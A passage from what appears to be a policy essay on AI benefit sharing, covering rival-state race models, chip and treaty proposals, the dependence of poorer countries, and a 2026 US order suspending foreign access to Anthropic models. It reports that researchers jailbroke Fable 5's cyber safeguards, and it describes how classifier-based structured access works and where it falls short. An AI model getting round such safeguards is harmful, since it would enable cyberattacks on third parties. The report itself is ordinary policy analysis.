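If shared knowledge narrows the gap between the leading state and one that is behind, it can also lead the trailing state to enter a race it would otherwise have avoided. Stafford and Trager's deal avoids this by keeping the gap constant, but real governments could not measure knowledge precisely enough to do that.

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models rival states that must choose between deploying a risky technology now and waiting until they understand it better. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is far behind, the laggard waits, and helping it catch up increases the danger to both. If they are bitter enemies and the laggard is fairly close behind, it may deploy early out of desperation, and helping it catch up makes everyone safer.

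Even safety knowledge can increase risk, because making a powerful system somewhat less dangerous may persuade a state to deploy it instead of a weaker, safer one. Beyond a certain level of safety, further improvements always reduce the total risk. That level is lower for bitter enemies, because they would deploy the powerful system anyway.

Rivals may also hold back without payment. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two companies that choose how fast to advance while safety research progresses at a fixed rate. If AI gets ahead of safety, both risk a disaster that would end their profits. In the model, the companies race when that risk is low. At intermediate levels either racing or mutual restraint can be stable, and at high levels racing is no longer stable. They think the results might also apply to the US and China. If so, payments would be most necessary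 when rivals think the danger is small, which is also when a leader has the least reason to pay. Restraint is also harder to sustain in this model when companies can hide their progress until they release a product, so openness about unreleased systems might support restraint in a way that gifts could not.

### Bargains proposed for AI

Most AI versions of the bargain offer access to chips, because chips are scarce and easier to count than software. Cullen O'Keefe's 2024 proposal, "Chips for Peace", adapts Eisenhower's idea. Member countries would regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits widely and jointly restrict supplies to countries outside the group.

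In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) develops this idea into a "Secure Chips Agreement". A country could import large quantities of the most advanced chips only if an international agency certified its rules for frontier AI, and it would have to adopt the agency's safeguards and keep track of its chips. The agreement would need only a few participants to work, since the US, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea dominate the supply chain. Chips also go out of date quickly, so buyers would have to keep complying to get new ones.

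That gives the suppliers lasting leverage, but it reverses the logic of Stafford and Trager's deal. A country that depends on each new shipment gradually loses the ability to leave the agreement, so it has little protection if the suppliers break their promises. Belfield acknowledges that the scheme would encourage smuggling and could repeat the nuclear treaty's division between haves and have-nots. He also expects the agency to begin with American allies and without China. The agreement might influence big importers such as the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, but it would not by itself restrain China, the main competitor.

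Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, start with that competitor. Their draft treaty, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has the US and China lead a coalition that bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a limit that several existing models exceed. Members would put any cluster of more than 16 top-end chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, under monitoring. In return, they could keep using existing AI and would get security and access to infrastructure for permitted purposes. Countries that stayed out could face sanctions. The treaty would require far more than Belfield's proposal, and the benefits are a secondary motive, because the two leading powers would sign out of fear of extinction and the access would help to bring in everyone else.

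A treaty like this also needs terms for leaving. The nuclear treaty lets members withdraw over "extraordinary events", and Finke recommends a similar clause for AI with four months' notice, which is roughly the shortest time anyone has taken to build a frontier data centre. Allowing members to leave makes a treaty less permanent, but it also preserves the threat that Stafford and Trager's bargain relies on.

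The most generous proposal for poorer countries comes from the ICT4Peace Foundation. *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks* (Stauffacher, 2026) proposes binding rules only for the most extreme dangers, such as losing control of AI or AI helping people make biological weapons. The rules would cover only systems that are trained with about 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ operations and are also much more capable than earlier ones. Everything else would stay voluntary or be left to national governments. In exchange, countries would get funded help to adapt open-weight models to their own needs, shared regional computing centres, and openly available models maintained as public goods. Stauffacher warns that much of the Global South thinks the nuclear powers never properly kept their promises under Article IV of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so the help must be "real, funded, and early".

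Receiving benefits in exchange for restraint would be a very good deal for most countries, because they would be promising not to do something they cannot afford to do anyway. Their main contributions would be political support for the rules and a refusal to host projects that break them. That refusal could be valuable if companies went looking for a country without rules. But the restraint that matters most would have to come from the US and China, which would also be expected to provide much of the help.

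## When does sharing create danger or dependence?

A country that shares advanced AI cannot stop people from misusing it if it keeps too little control, but keeping a lot would let it monitor the recipients or cut them off. Dennis and colleagues warn of both dangers and think the harm from some kinds of sharing could outweigh the benefits.

### Misuse and recall

Advanced AI has both peaceful and harmful uses, so widening access to it also increases the number of people who could do harm. Dennis and colleagues mention intrusive government surveillance and new biological weapons, but note that experts disagree about how likely these are. Such harm could cross borders, and poorer countries would have fewer resources to respond, so recipients have their own reasons to want safeguards.

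AI with dangerous cybersecurity capabilities already exists. In June 2026, Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Claude Mythos 5 finds and exploits software vulnerabilities better than all but the most skilled human experts, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted partners who use it to defend software. Claude Fable 5 went to the general public with strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Dennis and colleagues had suggested sharing AI without the capabilities that matter most for national security, though they expected this to be hard. With Fable 5, Anthropic tried to do this for hundreds of millions of people.

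Such safeguards hold only while the developer keeps the model on its own servers. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can retrain it to ignore its restrictions, and the developer can't see what users ask it or take it back. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that once developers publish the weights and lose control of them, export controls can work only at the right chokepoints. A government might still restrict the chips needed to run a very large model for many users, but that would not stop someone from running a smaller one on a few machines.

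The danger a release adds depends on what people can already get. Soon after Fable 5 came out, researchers at Amazon found a way past some of its safeguards and used it to identify several software flaws. Anthropic then tested less capable models and found that many, including Kimi K2.7 from Moonshot AI, a Chinese company known for open-weight models, could find the same flaws. Withholding a capability doesn't protect anyone if anyone can already download it. An open release is easiest to defend when the model is well behind the leading ones, because others will have had time to discover its dangers and repair the software it could attack. Even then, nobody can recall the model if it turns out to have a danger that everyone overlooked.

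Over time, sharing chips and training methods could bring more developers to the frontier and increase the pressure to skip safety tests, as some race models predict. Few low- and middle-income countries are close enough to the frontier for this to matter soon.

### Safeguards and what they cost the user

The least drastic safeguard Dennis and colleagues propose is structured access, in which people use a model through a controlled channel, usually an API, without receiving the model itself. The developer can limit how far customers change the model's behaviour and block those who break the rules. Anthropic does this partly with classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers for signs of danger.

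Classifiers make mistakes, so Anthropic sets them to block many requests that are probably harmless. After the Amazon report, it trained a new classifier that stops the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also interrupts more ordinary coding work. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting past safeguards. Structured access reduces misuse but does not eliminate it, and it hinders some honest users.

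When a donor shares computing power, the cloud provider could classify customers' workloads to check that nobody is training a high-risk model. This should work best for large training runs, which occupy many chips for a long time. It is less likely to catch someone who rents a few chips to run an existing harmful model. Providers could also offer ready-made tools instead of direct use of the machines. This would presumably make misuse harder, but it would leave local developers less freedom to build something new.

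A more ambitious idea is to build controls into the chips themselves, so that some limits would apply even to hardware the recipient owns. Dennis and colleagues say the feasibility and drawbacks of this idea need substantial research. Built-in controls would also not affect chips already in use.

All these safeguards give an outsider information about users or power over them. Anthropic keeps data from Fable 5's customers for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It has also promised to tell the US government about significant patterns of misuse. A foreign health ministry that wants to use the model has to accept both arrangements. Dennis and colleagues call this a "fundamental tension", because a country would gain access to AI by accepting outside controls that reduce its self-determination.

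The balance differs between the forms of sharing. These ratings are rough judgements that follow from the arguments above.

| What a country receives | Risk of misuse | Can the supplier withdraw it? | Dependence on the supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| API access | Lower, since the developer can monitor and block users | Yes, within hours | High |
| Open weights | Higher, since users can remove the safeguards | No | Low for that model, but better ones may not follow |
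| Cloud compute | Medium, since the provider can check large workloads | Yes | High |
| Owned chips | Higher, unless the chips have built-in controls | Rarely, but it can refuse to sell replacements | Medium, and rising as the chips age |
| Cash | Low, though the money can buy any of the above | Only future payments | Low for a single payment, higher if a budget relies on it every year |

Cash is the only option listed that is hard to misuse directly and impossible to take back once paid, but a country that spends it on foreign AI services becomes dependent on their supplier instead. Combining options may be the best protection. For example, a ministry could use a leading model through an API and keep an older open-weight model ready to run essential services if the supplier cuts off access.

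### How the US has restricted access

For several years the US, with help from Japan and the Netherlands, has restricted exports of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China. In January 2025, the Biden administration extended the restrictions to much of the world. Its AI Diffusion Rule exempted 18 close allies from limits on chip purchases, set ceilings for most other countries and put the weights of the most advanced closed models under export control. The Trump administration rescinded the rule in May 2025, as an essay published by the Harvard Law Review notes. India and Kenya, for example, had no formal say in either the ceiling on their chip purchases or its removal.

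A year later the US government restricted access to finished models. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, calls this the first use of export controls to limit access to an AI model. The reason was the jailbreak Amazon had found. David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead AI adviser, said the jailbreak could produce a working cyber weapon and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the jailbreak had revealed only minor flaws, which other public models could also find. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available worldwide again the next day.

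The order applied to all foreigners, including those from allied countries, those living in the US and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality as they logged in, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. Its older models stayed available, so a foreign business that could manage with one of them, or with another company's model, lost fairly little.

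A set of American organisations regained access to Mythos 5 after the US government approved it on 26 June. Four days later, Anthropic was still working with the government to restore access for its other partners, both American and foreign. Some foreign organisations that defend software therefore had to wait for the US government's permission to use the strongest tool for that work, while some of their American counterparts already had it.

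Switching companies offers little protection when the alternatives answer to the same government. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, reports that on 26 June OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of trusted partners at the government's request. OpenAI did not get approval for a broad launch until July. The think tank is a strong critic of the administration, but it quotes OpenAI's own announcement. Over the summer the government drew up a "voluntary framework" for such releases but did not publish it. In October Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that it was unknown whether the framework bars companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

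The legal basis for the June order is also uncertain. A customer who uses a model through an API never receives the weights, and Rozenshtein points out that export controls have not traditionally covered remote use of American software. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would extend export controls to remote access. Anthropic complied with the June order within hours, so the legal uncertainty did not help foreign users.

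### From dependence to coercion

The June order shows that foreign users can lose access because of a quarrel that has nothing to do with them. It is poor evidence that the US uses AI to coerce other countries, because the dispute was between an American company and its own government, who had already been fighting over military contracts. Rozenshtein also identifies a limit on the government's power to cut off access. A prolonged ban could have shaken confidence in the American AI industry, so the government had a reason to settle quickly.

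Dennis and colleagues describe two ways a government could deliberately coerce another country. It could restrict a technology that would otherwise have spread through ordinary trade, then offer to relax the restriction in return for concessions. Or a supplier's government could exploit existing dependence by threatening to cut off the AI behind a country's public services unless that country changed its policies.

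Conditions attached at the start can make the second threat more effective. A donor might require recipients to use only its own companies' cloud services, or forbid them to develop competing models, and either condition would prevent them from building an alternative. Even without a threat, a broken promise can leave a country more vulnerable than if it had received no offer, because it has made plans around the offer.

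In *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025) question the word "sharing", which they say may mirror dependency, and object that talk of "benefits" hides the extractive origins of the profits. They think AI benefit sharing is becoming a contest for influence between the US and China, with poorer countries under pressure to choose a side. Foreign aid has long been a similar contest, but many mid-sized countries can offer aid and few can offer advanced AI, so recipients of AI have fewer alternatives.

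Their historical evidence comes from health and space. Poorer countries have supplied genetic samples for research in richer ones but, despite international agreements, have usually not received the resulting benefits, such as products for fighting pandemics. The UN called for space exploration to benefit all humankind, but most of the gains were not shared so widely. These are mainly examples of unkept promises, so they support scepticism about pledges more than the fear of coercion. The point about alternatives is stronger. It implies that dependence becomes less dangerous as the number of independent suppliers grows, and that Chinese and American models are worth more to a country that can use both than to one that has to choose.

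Okolo and Raji (2026), in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, describe a dependence that persists even if access is never cut off. Countries adopt systems that were trained mainly on Western data and may fit local conditions badly. They also come under pressure to follow rules written elsewhere, such as the EU's AI Act. Okolo and Raji call this a contemporary form of technological colonialism. Open-weight models that local developers can adapt might help.

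These critics want different terms and do not oppose sharing itself. Wiaterek and Snoeij suggest looking for countries with enough bargaining power to demand better deals. Their main candidate is India, which they describe as OpenAI's second-largest market. India could ask for both access to leading models and help in developing its own. It is uncertain whether India would use its power on behalf of smaller countries, since an AI company could satisfy India with terms that it offers to nobody else.

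### Guarantees and a say in the terms

Wiaterek and Snoeij also co-wrote a more constructive proposal with 17 others. *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025), published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, defines benefit sharing as fair access to AI's opportunities and gains "under conditions of safety". It combines redistribution of economic gains, technology transfer with training, and non-proliferation of dangerous capabilities.

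Money, technology transfer and restrictions are best considered together. Money alone leaves a country reliant on foreign AI, technology transfer alone can spread dangerous capabilities, and restrictions alone look like an attempt by the leading countries to protect their advantage. But somebody has to decide which capabilities are too dangerous to share. If only the suppliers' governments decide, they can restrict whatever they like in the name of safety, and recipients will still depend on them.

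Bioni and colleagues, a group of experts who advised the G7 in February 2026, focus on the risk that access to AI will be withdrawn. They call current access "fragile and reversible". They want enforceable guarantees, including binding access rights, jointly governed infrastructure and continuity clauses, which keep a service running through a disruption. They also recommend public purchasing rules that require portable data, so that governments can switch suppliers more easily.

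Such guarantees would have been hard to keep under the June order. A continuity clause could oblige a company to give notice before ending a service, or to keep an older model running, but a company cannot promise to disobey its own government. The government itself would have to make the binding promise, and it would almost certainly insist on an exception for national security, the ground on which the US acted. Guarantees are therefore more plausible for older models and routine services than for the most capable systems. Infrastructure under joint control and open-weight models that a country has already downloaded offer firmer protection, because they depend less on one government keeping its word.

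Poorer countries have had little part in writing the rules. Dennis and colleagues cite a UN study of seven major AI governance initiatives outside the UN. Only G7 members, with 9% of the world's people, belonged to all seven, and 118 countries belonged to none. Wider participation would probably change what the rules cover. The African Union's 2024 AI strategy, which Okolo and Raji describe, lists environmental damage and threats to African values among the main risks of AI. The risks it covers include electronic waste, data centres that strain water supplies, and the loss of indigenous knowledge. Safeguards against cyberattacks and biological weapons would not address these risks.

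Dennis and colleagues wanted a forum in which recipients could say whether they prefer computing power, cheaper access or money, and negotiate what assurances they would get in return. They thought the UN's planned Global Dialogue on AI Governance might be a suitable forum, despite the UN's slowness. The General Assembly set it up in August 2025, with sessions planned for Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027. Every member state can take part, including the 118, but the dialogue cannot bind governments or companies.

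Dennis and colleagues' other candidate was the series of global AI summits, which had brought in China and obtained safety commitments from leading companies. The closing declaration of the February 2026 summit in New Delhi referred to a Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI, a voluntary framework for widening access to basic AI resources. Because the charter was voluntary, it gave countries no claim against the US when the June order came.

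Britain plans to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI when it leads the G20 in 2027. The themes it announced in November 2026 are human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Beneficial use could cover benefit sharing, but the themes don't include guaranteed access. Most of the world's poorest countries are not individual members of the G20, where the African Union represents its 55 members.
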